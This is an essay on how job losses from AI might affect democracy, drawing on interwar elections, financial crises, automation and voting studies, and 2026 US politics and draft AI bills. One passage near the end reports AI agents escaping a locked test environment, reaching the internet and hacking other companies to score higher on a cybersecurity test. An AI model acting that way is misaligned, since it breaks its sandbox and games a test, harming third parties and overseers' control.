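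Warnings about AI and democracy often cite Germany. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell points out that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, when Hitler took power. About a quarter of American workers were also unemployed that year, but the United States remained a democracy.

*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines support for parties that wanted to replace the political system, using 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. Slow growth over three years or more was associated with more votes for far-right parties of this kind, which the paper calls fascist for short. One bad year had no reliable effect. Communist parties did not gain in the same way.

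The effect of growth was modest. Where a fascist party already had some support, a fall of 12.7 percentage points in three-year growth was associated with a rise of about 1.75 points in its vote share. Germany's three-year growth fell from 18.1 percent in 1928 to −15.8 percent in 1932. On this estimate, the slump would have added 4.7 points to the far-right vote, which actually rose by about 40 points. The estimate for countries that were not democracies before 1914 is 7.8 points, still a small part of the actual rise.

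The link between growth and the fascist vote was about 86 percent weaker in countries that had been democracies before 1914. After 1929, fascist parties gained more than 8 points on average in countries that had lost the First World War, even excluding Germany, and 2.5 points in other countries. These results are reassuring for long-established democracies, but they depend heavily on the few countries that had large fascist parties.

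Election results also miss some of the ways democracies ended. Soldiers seized power in Poland and Portugal in 1926, and the king of Yugoslavia abolished its constitution in January 1929. A study of voting would not count these events as gains for extremists, and the Depression could not have caused them because it had not yet begun.

### Who turned to the Nazis

Germans who suffered in the Depression turned to different parties. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) found that the voters hurt most belonged to separate groups with different interests. Unemployed workers more often turned to the Communists. The Nazis did especially well among people who had become poorer but were unlikely to become unemployed, such as self-employed shopkeepers. The unemployment rate alone would therefore have been a poor guide to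 where the Nazis would gain.

These differences came on top of a broad national shift. In a passage quoted in Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler "normal" in economic context*, King and colleagues report that most social groups moved toward the Nazis by about the same amount. Catholic areas were an exception, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), partly because the Catholic Church urged its members not to vote for the Nazis and ran relatively well-funded welfare programs. The evidence does not show how much each contributed.

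Government policy probably added to the Nazi vote. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut public spending and raised taxes, partly because he thought visible suffering would persuade other countries to end Germany's reparations payments. Nazi support rose more in places with deeper austerity, even after allowing for differences in unemployment, wages and output. The failure of a large bank, Danatbank, in 1931 had a similar effect. Towns that depended on it suffered larger falls in income, and the Nazis gained up to 2.5 percentage points more there than elsewhere. These comparisons suggest that a different economic policy would have reduced the Nazi vote, although they cannot measure how much austerity or the banking crisis raised it nationwide.

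### Financial crises and ordinary recessions

The interwar years were unusual, so a longer record is useful. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It compares recessions that came with a banking crisis to ordinary recessions, and to severe recessions without a banking crisis, in which output per person fell faster than in the average financial crisis.

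The table shows how much the far-right share of the vote had risen five years after each kind of recession began. The figures are approximate percentages of the earlier share, not percentage points, so a rise of 36 percent would take a party from 10 to about 14 percent of the vote.

| Type of recession | 1919–38 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| With a banking crisis | 38 | 36 |
| Ordinary | 22 | 9 |
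| Severe, without a banking crisis | 26 | 29 (very uncertain) |

Since 1950, ordinary recessions have had little clear effect on the far-right vote, but banking crises have increased it greatly, weakened governments and led to more street protests. Funke and colleagues conclude that financial crises are politically worse than other slumps of similar depth. Their evidence is strong on government support and protest. It is weaker on the far-right vote, because after five years the estimated effect of severe slumps without a banking crisis is almost as large as the effect of banking crises, and so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or much larger.

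Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a natural disaster but blame politicians for a banking crisis, especially if the government bails out the banks. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, the political effect of job losses from AI would depend partly on whether voters saw them as unavoidable or as the result of choices by companies and politicians.

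The effects were mostly temporary. The rise in far-right voting was no longer statistically clear after eight years, and most other measures had returned to their earlier levels within ten. But a government elected during those years can make lasting changes, and displaced workers' losses often continue longer.

### Spending cuts and unrest

Unrest also depends on how governments respond to a slump. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* used *New York Times* reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when public spending rose. The average was 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 when they cut it by 5 percent or more. Tax increases had little effect.

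A bad economy could cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also predicted each country's cuts from what its neighbors had done earlier. This method gave similar results, but it does not remove the problem completely, since a slump or a wave of protest can also cross borders.

In their estimates, spending cuts mattered more than growth. For a country of 10 million people whose economy was shrinking by 2 percent, raising the cuts from 1 to 10 percent of GDP increased the predicted number of events from 0.1 to 1 a year. If cuts stayed at 1 percent but the economy shrank by 10 percent, the number rose only to 0.27. Cuts of 10 percent are very rare, so this comparison exaggerates the difference a typical budget would make.

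Most of the extra events were demonstrations, riots and strikes, not assassinations or attempted coups. The link appeared only in democracies, where people can protest more safely. Ponticelli and Voth cite research showing that governments usually do not lose votes after making cuts. Much of the unrest in their data could therefore be people using their political rights rather than a sign that a system is about to fail.

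### Two theories of discontent in a boom

None of these slumps came during a boom, but two theories of unrest are relevant to booms. According to the theory of relative deprivation, which the political scientist Ted Gurr developed most fully, people rebel when they have much less than they believe they should have. Surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War provide a well-known example. Promotion was common in the air force and rare in the military police, but airmen were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than military policemen were. The airmen compared themselves with the many colleagues who had been promoted.

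James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. In his theory, people come to expect further gains during the good years. When conditions suddenly get worse, their expectations keep rising for a while, and the gap between what they expect and what they get becomes intolerable. On a graph, living standards look like an upside-down J. Davies's examples included the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

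The theories make different predictions about a long pause in wage growth. Suppose a worker earns 100 and expects a 2 percent raise every year. After ten years without a raise, the worker earns 18 percent less than expected (100 instead of about 122). A pay cut of about 16 percent would open the same gap within one year (84 instead of 102). Relative deprivation theory predicts anger in both cases, but Davies's theory predicts a revolt only after the pay cut. Under Davies's theory, a long pause in wage growth should therefore be much less dangerous than mass layoffs.

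Seeing other people get richer in a boom should make displaced workers even angrier, but perhaps not immediately. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers who are stuck feel hopeful because they expect their turn to come soon. If it doesn't, they become furious, and some cross into the other lane. If Hirschman is right, people left behind in a boom may be patient for several years and then quickly turn against it, so early calm would be weak evidence of lasting support.

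Davies's theory is harder to apply to a boom because the reversal would affect only part of the population. It would fit a lawyer who had expected a rising income and lost her job better than a carpenter whose pay was still growing, although he might worry about his children's prospects. Whether the lawyer's anger threatened the political system would depend on how many people shared it.

History supports both theories only loosely. The farm laborers who joined the Swing riots had not enjoyed a long rise in living standards, as Davies's theory requires. American incomes grew through most of the 1920s and then collapsed, but no revolution followed. Researchers also rarely have surveys of what people expected before a revolt, so they can easily infer afterwards that expectations must have been too high.

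The sociologist Charles Tilly also objected that grievances are common but revolts are rare. He argued that revolt depends on whether people can organize and whether the authorities can suppress them. Britain fits this account well, since the Chartists had many grievances and organized on a large scale but faced a united state. Discontent may matter most when elites are already divided.

### Transitions that passed without a breakdown

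Machines have displaced far more people than have rioted against them. Hand spinning, for example, once employed about 8 percent of the British population. Crowds attacked spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, but the loss of the trade never led to a movement as large as the Luddites or the Swing riots.

The decline in American farm employment is the largest peaceful case. Farming employed about 41 percent of workers in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 4 percent in 1970, as tractors, cotton pickers and other advances let fewer people grow more. From 1945 to 1970, its share of employment fell by about half a percentage point a year. By comparison, AI displaces up to 2.6 percent of the workforce a year in Levy Yeyati's slow transition. Part of the adjustment in farming happened as older farmers retired and many farmers' children took other jobs.

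Farmers did rebel during these decades, but mainly over debt and prices. In April 1933, a crowd in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge out of his courtroom and threatened to hang him because he would not promise to stop foreclosures. Crop prices had collapsed in the Depression, and farmers could not repay their loans. Congress responded with price supports and help with mortgages, and the protests faded.

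Postwar automation caused more worry than unrest. In the United States, more than half of coal miners' jobs disappeared in the 1950s as mining companies brought in new machines and many customers switched from coal to oil and gas. The miners' union had accepted the machines in return for better pay and benefits for those who remained. West Coast dockworkers agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanize, and in exchange the employers paid for early retirement and promised not to lay off regular workers because of it. National unemployment fell from about 7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969, so most displaced workers could find other jobs.

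These transitions still caused hardship. Parts of the Appalachian coal region stayed poor for decades. Mechanical cotton pickers displaced Black farm laborers in the South, most of whom could not vote, and many of them moved to northern cities. Riots broke out in several of those cities in the 1960s. Discrimination and police violence were major causes, but a shortage of factory jobs may also have contributed. A transition may therefore avoid a political crisis because the people it harmed had little power, even if their losses were large.

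A few cases, whether peaceful or violent, cannot establish a general pattern, and nobody has assembled a record of technology shocks comparable to the long records of recessions. But farming and coal mining show that machines can remove a large share of an industry's jobs without bringing down a democracy. Other industries were growing at the time, and farming had decades to adjust, but neither condition is certain with AI.

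### How far financial crises can stand in for a technology shock

Most of the statistical evidence on instability comes from slumps that began with a financial crisis or war. A technology shock differs from these in ways that could make the political reaction weaker or stronger. In a financial crisis, output falls and many rich people lose money too. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the New Deal, the US reforms of the 1930s, was possible partly because the Depression had also hurt the financial elite. In an AI boom, the owners of AI companies would be richer than ever and better able to resist such reforms.

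On the other hand, a growing economy can afford to compensate people who lose their jobs. Germany in 1931 had a shrinking economy and could hardly borrow. A government in an AI boom might not need to cut spending, which would remove one of the clearest causes of unrest. But it would need new sources of revenue. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. If total pay fell by 10 percent and these taxes fell in proportion, the US government would lose almost 7 percent of its revenue just as more people needed help. Unless the government taxed profits or wealth more heavily, it could end up making the same kind of spending cuts after a technology shock as after a financial crisis.

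The sizes of these effects therefore can't be applied to a technological boom. The estimates from the 1930s relate votes to falling output, so for a boom they would predict fewer extremist votes, no matter how many people lost their jobs. Some broader patterns are more likely to apply, because they appear in very different settings. Long periods of hardship were more dangerous than short ones in the interwar elections, and the Swing riots were less common where laborers could find other work. The evidence is weakest on how established democracies would respond to prolonged job losses during a boom, because none of these studies includes such a case.

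A new technology can also bring on a financial crisis. Overinvestment in railways contributed to the British crisis of 1847 and the American panic of 1873. Chartism revived in the slump after the 1847 crisis, before the meeting in London in April 1848. If an AI investment boom ended in a banking crisis, the evidence on financial crises would apply much more directly, and governments would face falling output while workers were losing jobs to AI.

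## How automation and AI change votes and political attitudes

Industrial robots spread through Western Europe and the United States from the 1990s, mostly while output was growing, so elections since then are a closer guide to politics in an AI boom than elections during the slumps of the 1930s. People and places more exposed to robots moved toward the nationalist right, usually by a few percentage points. Surveys about AI find widespread worry about jobs, but so far little evidence that this worry affects which party people support.

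### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to robots using the industries its people had worked in before robots became common:

regional exposure = sum across industries of (share of the region's workers in the industry × new robots per worker in the industry)

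Suppose carmakers install 10 new robots per 1,000 workers and other industries install none. A region where 20 percent of workers made cars has an exposure of 2, and a region where 2 percent did has an exposure of 0.2.

Comparing exposure directly with votes could understate the effect of robots, because firms buy more robots when business is good, and good times may also keep voters loyal to mainstream parties. Anelli and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument. For a French region, they replaced the number of new robots in French car factories with the average for car factories in the other countries, and did the same for every industry. They used the result to predict the region's exposure, then tested whether regions with higher predicted exposure voted differently. A boom in France may affect how many robots French firms buy, but it should have little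 effect on purchases in Sweden or Spain, so predicted exposure mostly reflects improvements in robots that became available everywhere.

This method fails if something else hit the same industries in many countries at once, as Chinese competition did. In their analysis of individual voters, Anelli and colleagues found similar results after controlling for each region's exposure to Chinese imports. The results also held when they based the instrument on robots in North America, Japan and South Korea.

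A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points. These parties averaged 5.7 percent of the vote, so the effect is large relative to their usual support but small relative to the whole electorate.

A person's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to automation. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now works as a janitor would seem safe. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region, and how easily machines could do those jobs. In the published version, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, the link between exposure and radical-right voting held after controls for nativism, cultural traditionalism and fear of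 losing status. Bocconi University, where the three work, reports that radical-right support is 3.5 points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th.

One weakness of the individual measure is that education affects votes in ways unrelated to robots. When the 2019 version added controls for occupation and personal values, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter. The voting data come from the European Social Survey, which asks people how they voted in the last election. Some answers may also be inaccurate, as *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* points out, because that election may have been years earlier.

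### Why the left did not gain

In Anelli and colleagues' data, exposure to robots did not clearly help left-wing parties, even though workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution. It reduced support for pro-trade left-wing parties and for the liberal right, and left-wing parties that opposed free trade made no clear gains.

One possible reason automation increases support for the radical right is that voters blame foreigners for losses that machines caused. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to choose workers to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggested that another reason may be the decline of labor unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. In later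 research on 15 countries, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions with more robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries with weaker unions. That fits Stanig's explanation, but it doesn't show that these workers would have voted for the left if they had stayed in a union.

### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots decided the 2016 presidential election. They measured the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. In a simple comparison, the Republican gain was 1.33 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th.

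The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points with controls for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. It rises to 0.9 points with an instrument that combines each area's industries in 1980 with later robot adoption in the United States. The European estimates also depend heavily on the instrument.

| Comparison | Without an instrument | With an instrument |
|---|---|---|
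| Western European regions, one standard deviation more exposure | 0.8 points more for the radical right | 1.8 points |
| Western European individuals, one standard deviation more exposure | 1.7 points more for the radical right | 2.8 points |
| US counties, 75th against 25th percentile of exposure | 0.4 points more for Trump | 0.9 points |

Frey and colleagues also tried an instrument based on robots in ten European countries. With all the controls, it barely predicted US exposure to robots, and the resulting estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Their main instrument relies on US robot purchases, so other changes that affected the same US industries are more likely to bias its estimate.

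They then calculated who would have won if robot exposure had hardly increased after 2011. Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the election. But he would have lost Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote, and Clinton would have needed that state for an Electoral College majority. The calculation uses the larger estimate, from the instrument. With the smaller one, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton, and Trump would still have won. Robots may well have helped him, but in an election this close, many other things could also have changed the result.

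### Trade and polarization

Import competition affects workers in similar ways to automation, and its political effects in the United States are better documented. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared areas whose industries faced more or less competition from China. It isolated the growth in imports caused by China's rising capacity to export rather than by American demand.

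Between 2000 and 2016, areas that faced more competition from imports shifted toward Republican presidential candidates. They also watched more Fox News, and both left-wing and right-wing donors there gave more to campaigns, but moderate donors did not. Majority-white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while areas where most people belonged to minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues consider the evidence strong but not definitive, and warn that dividing the data by race increases the risk of chance findings.

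Trade had little effect on the Republican share of the vote for Congress, and in some years the effect was negative. Republicans still won more seats because they gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were not close. An economic shock can therefore change who governs even if it barely changes the parties' overall vote shares.

### Workers who gain from new technology

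Workers who gain from new technology also change how they vote. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared industries by how much they invested in computers and software. Workers with a middle or high level of education generally benefited from this investment. They became more likely to vote, and more likely to support the Conservatives and the party in government. Gallego and colleagues therefore see these ordinary winners as a stabilizing force. Anelli and colleagues, discussing an early draft of the study, add that workers who lost out moved toward the anti-EU party UKIP, although the data were too limited for a firm conclusion.

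Studies that look only at the people who lose from automation can therefore exaggerate the threat to the political system. But many of the educated office workers who gained from computers do work that AI can now do. If AI made them worse off, there would be more discontented voters and fewer contented ones.

### Fear of AI and party choice

The newest evidence on AI is *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. A third of workers mainly valued the work itself, 26 percent the pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of others and 17 percent the status.

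People who thought AI was likely to replace them did not clearly differ from others in their support for right-wing or populist parties in any of these groups. For a party with 20 percent support, the estimates imply that support would be between 18.6 and 21.6 percent, depending on the group, among people whose perceived threat was one standard deviation higher. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

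However, the question about replacement may be a poor measure of fear. People who expected AI to take over their own jobs were, on average, less negative about its effect on politics. About half of those who valued something other than pay expected AI to make more work available in their industry. Some of them were probably enthusiasts who thought they would find something better. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were much more negative, and in Britain they were more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged". The survey was also conducted only once, so distrust of the system could have caused the pessimism about AI, or the reverse.

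Fear also depends on more than a person's actual risk. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norway, notes that low-skilled workers have more reason to fear robots because they do more routine work, but that highly skilled workers may worry more because they may read more about automation. The robot studies measured exposure whether or not voters had noticed it. A displaced worker might blame immigrants or the government rather than machines. The lack of a link between fear of AI and populist voting is therefore weak evidence that actual job losses would have no effect.

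### What people say and what they do

People are much more likely to say they want action on AI than to take any themselves. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who had not read any political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, about 43 percent said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent did so on the website Change.org. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

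Battiston and colleagues also tested the effects of political messages about AI by randomly assigning most participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician.

| Statement | Demand for intervention | Willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear effect |
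| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |

The study's conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is stronger than its results support. The pessimistic statement, which a populist would be most likely to use, did not reduce willingness to sign. It did not increase willingness either, which suggests that speeches alone will not start a movement. Two months later, the three statements had no detectable effect on people's policy views.

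The messages generally drew people toward the moderate petition. But they had the opposite effect and increased polarization among people who were not in work or education, or whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. These groups are the most likely to matter if AI starts to displace many workers. The survey took place before AI agents came into wide use, so opinions may have changed since.

In spring 2026, AI was still not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. In a Fox News poll that let people answer in their own words, at most 1 percent named it as the top issue. Voters may worry about AI but still vote on prices or immigration, at least until they or people they know lose jobs.

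### Anger at the wrong target

Voters who do lose jobs to AI may demand limits on immigration or trade. *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025, not McGuire's essay of the same title) describes a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Each participant read four of 81 scenarios, in which either AI or offshoring changed employment and prices by different amounts. They then rated possible responses from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

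Retraining was the most popular response, averaging about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2, although neither would stop a company from using AI. Among Republicans, limits on immigration averaged 4.0, higher than retraining. The essay also cites research by the political scientist Nicole Wu. When she told Americans that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats became more hostile to trade.

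These results fit the European finding that nationalist parties gained from automation even where robots rather than foreigners had changed the work. But participants gave up nothing by rating a policy highly, and they could support every policy at once. The survey shows that many people would accept limits on immigration as a response to AI, but it doesn't show that they would switch parties to get them.

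Politicians may also find it harder to win votes by promising protection from machines than from foreign competition. Battiston and colleagues cite research in which messages about protecting workers were less effective when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring or immigration. Such messages could become more effective if the public came to blame particular AI companies, because people dislike companies much more readily than they dislike a technology.

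### Would office workers react as factory workers did?

Office workers displaced by AI would differ from displaced factory workers in ways that matter for how they vote. More of them have degrees, and in Jacobs's survey graduates had about 39 percent lower odds of supporting a right-wing or populist party than similar people without degrees. Many also live in large cities. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that the five US states that use Anthropic's Claude most account for about half of its US use but only 38 percent of working-age people. If displacement followed the same pattern, many of the people affected would already be Democrats.

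The trade studies suggest that such voters would not all move right. The same competition from China helped conservatives in some places and liberals in others, depending on who lived there. In interwar Germany, too, unemployed workers and struggling shopkeepers turned to different extremist parties. Educated city dwellers might support higher taxes on AI companies or a party further to the left. In Jacobs's British data, people who valued the company of others at work favored redistribution more if they expected AI to replace them.

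Losing status could still push some displaced professionals toward the radical right. In Jacobs's survey, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to value their jobs for reasons other than money. A lawyer who ends up in casual work may feel the loss of standing at least as strongly as a machinist would. But nobody has yet observed how a large group of professionals votes after machines replace them, and evidence from factory workers isn't enough to show how they would vote.

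The reaction may also spread beyond the people who lose their jobs. A recession that puts 5 percent of workers out of work can change the votes of many times that number. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg in which voters judged the economy by how people like themselves were doing. An electrician with a secure job might therefore vote differently because his daughter could not find work after college.

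### Can compensation prevent a backlash?

If lost income caused the shift to the radical right, generous welfare should weaken it. Jane Gingrich tested this in 2019 and found that welfare made little difference. Jacobs calls her result a puzzle, since people who lose money should care about getting it back.

Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, published the same year, seems to contradict her. After 2010, the British government cut many welfare benefits, including housing benefit for tenants with a spare bedroom. Fetzer followed areas and individuals over time and found that those who lost more from the cuts shifted more toward supporting UKIP and leaving the European Union. Leave won the 2016 referendum with 51.9 percent of the vote, and he concluded that Remain could have won without the cuts. The areas hit hardest were also poorer and had often lost industry earlier, so the effect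 of the cuts is hard to separate completely from that of older grievances.

Both findings can be true, because Gingrich studied whether generous support reduces the backlash, while Fetzer studied what happens when a government cuts support. A family that has always been able to claim a benefit may not credit anyone for it. If the government cuts the benefit, the family loses money it was counting on and knows to blame the government. Spending cuts also led to more unrest in Ponticelli and Voth's European data.

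The two studies also concern different people. The voters Fetzer studied were receiving benefits, but most workers at risk from automation still have jobs. Unemployment benefits don't reach workers who fear replacement but remain employed. Anelli and colleagues found the link between automation and support for the radical right even among people in work, so unemployment benefits could not have compensated many of the voters concerned.

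Jacobs offers a third explanation, which is that money cannot replace everything a job provides. In a simplified form of his model:

payment needed to make up for a lost job = lost pay + the money value of the purpose, company and status that went with it

If this is right, even a benefit equal to full pay leaves some people worse off. A fifth of the workers in his survey would refuse to leave their jobs for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. But most would accept less than their full salary, with a median acceptable income of 80 percent of salary among those who valued the work itself and 70 percent among those who valued the pay. A generous income would therefore seem to be enough for the typical worker, although choosing to leave a job is easier to accept than being dismissed.

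Some forms of support may help if voters notice them. *The Coming AI Backlash* cites the political economist Yotam Margalit's finding that, during George W. Bush's presidency, the party in power did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining. However, those counties may also have been better organized or had more capable local officials. Wage insurance may have a political advantage because it supports people who are working again in worse-paid jobs. Overall, the evidence suggests that governments can make a backlash worse by cutting support, but it gives less reason to think that they can prevent one by adding more.

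### What outsider votes show about instability

By itself, a gain of two or three points for the radical right is weak evidence that a democracy is in danger, because radical-right voters may still trust elections to deliver the policies they want.

In Anelli and colleagues' data, people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with how democracy worked in their country and felt less able to influence politics. Such feelings could contribute to instability by making people more willing to support a leader who ignores courts or election results, but the study did not test this. A study of how robots affected votes in 2016 cannot show whether automation contributed to Trump's attempt to overturn his 2020 election loss or to his supporters' storming of the Capitol.

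How much a few percentage points matter also depends on the electoral system. Under proportional representation, a party that grows from 6 to 8 percent of the vote may stay in opposition, but a much smaller shift can decide a close US presidential election.

Voters may not return to their old parties once their living standards recover. According to research by Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser, cited in the 2025 essay, people in European democracies who turn to the far right after an economic loss tend to stay there. The rise in far-right voting that Funke and colleagues found after financial crises, however, was mostly temporary, possibly because a crisis ends sooner than a displaced worker's losses do.

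## Whether public anger weakens or strengthens AI rules

Anger about AI affected American elections in 2026, before AI had caused any mass job losses. Voters restricted data centers in dozens of places and gave control of Congress to the Democrats, many of whom had promised tougher AI rules. By early December, members of Congress had drafted the strictest federal AI bills so far, but none had become law.

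### The vote against data centers

Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a data center for Meta. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

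The campaigns were mostly about local issues. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity prices, local control and the speed of construction as voters' concerns. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organizer says rural voters resented officials who closed schools while giving billions to data centers. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) calls the land-use fights a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life, but we can't tell from the ballot results how many voters had jobs in mind.

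Polls differ on how much the issue mattered. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Wisconsin, only 10 percent of respondents put data centers among their top two issues, although 76 percent thought the costs outweighed the benefits, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. The exit poll probably overstates how many votes AI changed, because a voter can call any number of issues major.

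*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who thinks voters punished Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, as well as for supporting the AI industry. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the strongest supporters of data centers in Congress were the most likely to lose their seats. But Republicans lost seats across the country, so party affiliation may partly explain this pattern.

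Politicians changed course before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In September he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers, but he still lost in November. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, who had courted the industry for years, imposed new restrictions in August. If politicians believe an issue loses them votes, they may change policy even when most voters are focused on other issues.

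### A backlash during low unemployment

Unemployment was about 4 percent when Americans voted, and the mass AI layoffs many people feared had not happened. A backlash against AI can therefore occur without mass job loss. Job losses are also unlikely to explain the local results, since small Ohio towns and rural Texas presumably have fewer of the office jobs most exposed to AI than large cities do.

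Other kinds of hardship may have contributed. Prices had risen faster than the average worker's hourly pay over the previous year, and even a family with two secure jobs can struggle with its electricity bill. Cameron describes data centers as a proxy for broader worries about affordability. Some voters may have been reacting to losses they expected, as Dafoe thought people would, and others may have disliked the noise or the loss of farmland.

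This weakens the claim that falling living standards drive opposition to AI, but it doesn't show how people would react if AI did cause mass unemployment. The commentator Matthew Yglesias doubts that anti-AI populism will become a major electoral force, while ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* presents Leicht's case that even a small amount of AI unemployment could upend national politics. The 2026 results don't fit either view neatly. They may also be a poor guide to how governments would act when living standards fall, because a town with plenty of jobs can more easily turn down a construction project.

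### From a security incident to draft laws

The proposals to slow the most advanced AI arose instead from an incident that OpenAI revealed on July 21. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

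A week later, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatories. They were concerned that companies were competing intensely while AI sped up AI research itself. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026), which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. The employees may have planned the statement before the incident, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the incident led to the statement.

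In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This objection applies more strongly to voluntary agreements than to laws, although a leading company could also lobby for a law that burdens its rivals.

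Amodei's November essay outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of frontier AI more broadly. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

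Members of Congress were nevertheless writing similar ideas into bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities |
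| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Would require approval before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Would set no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act fits the definition of careful governance most closely because it covers testing, pacing and oversight. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those delayed measures would start in September 2028, two months before a presidential election.

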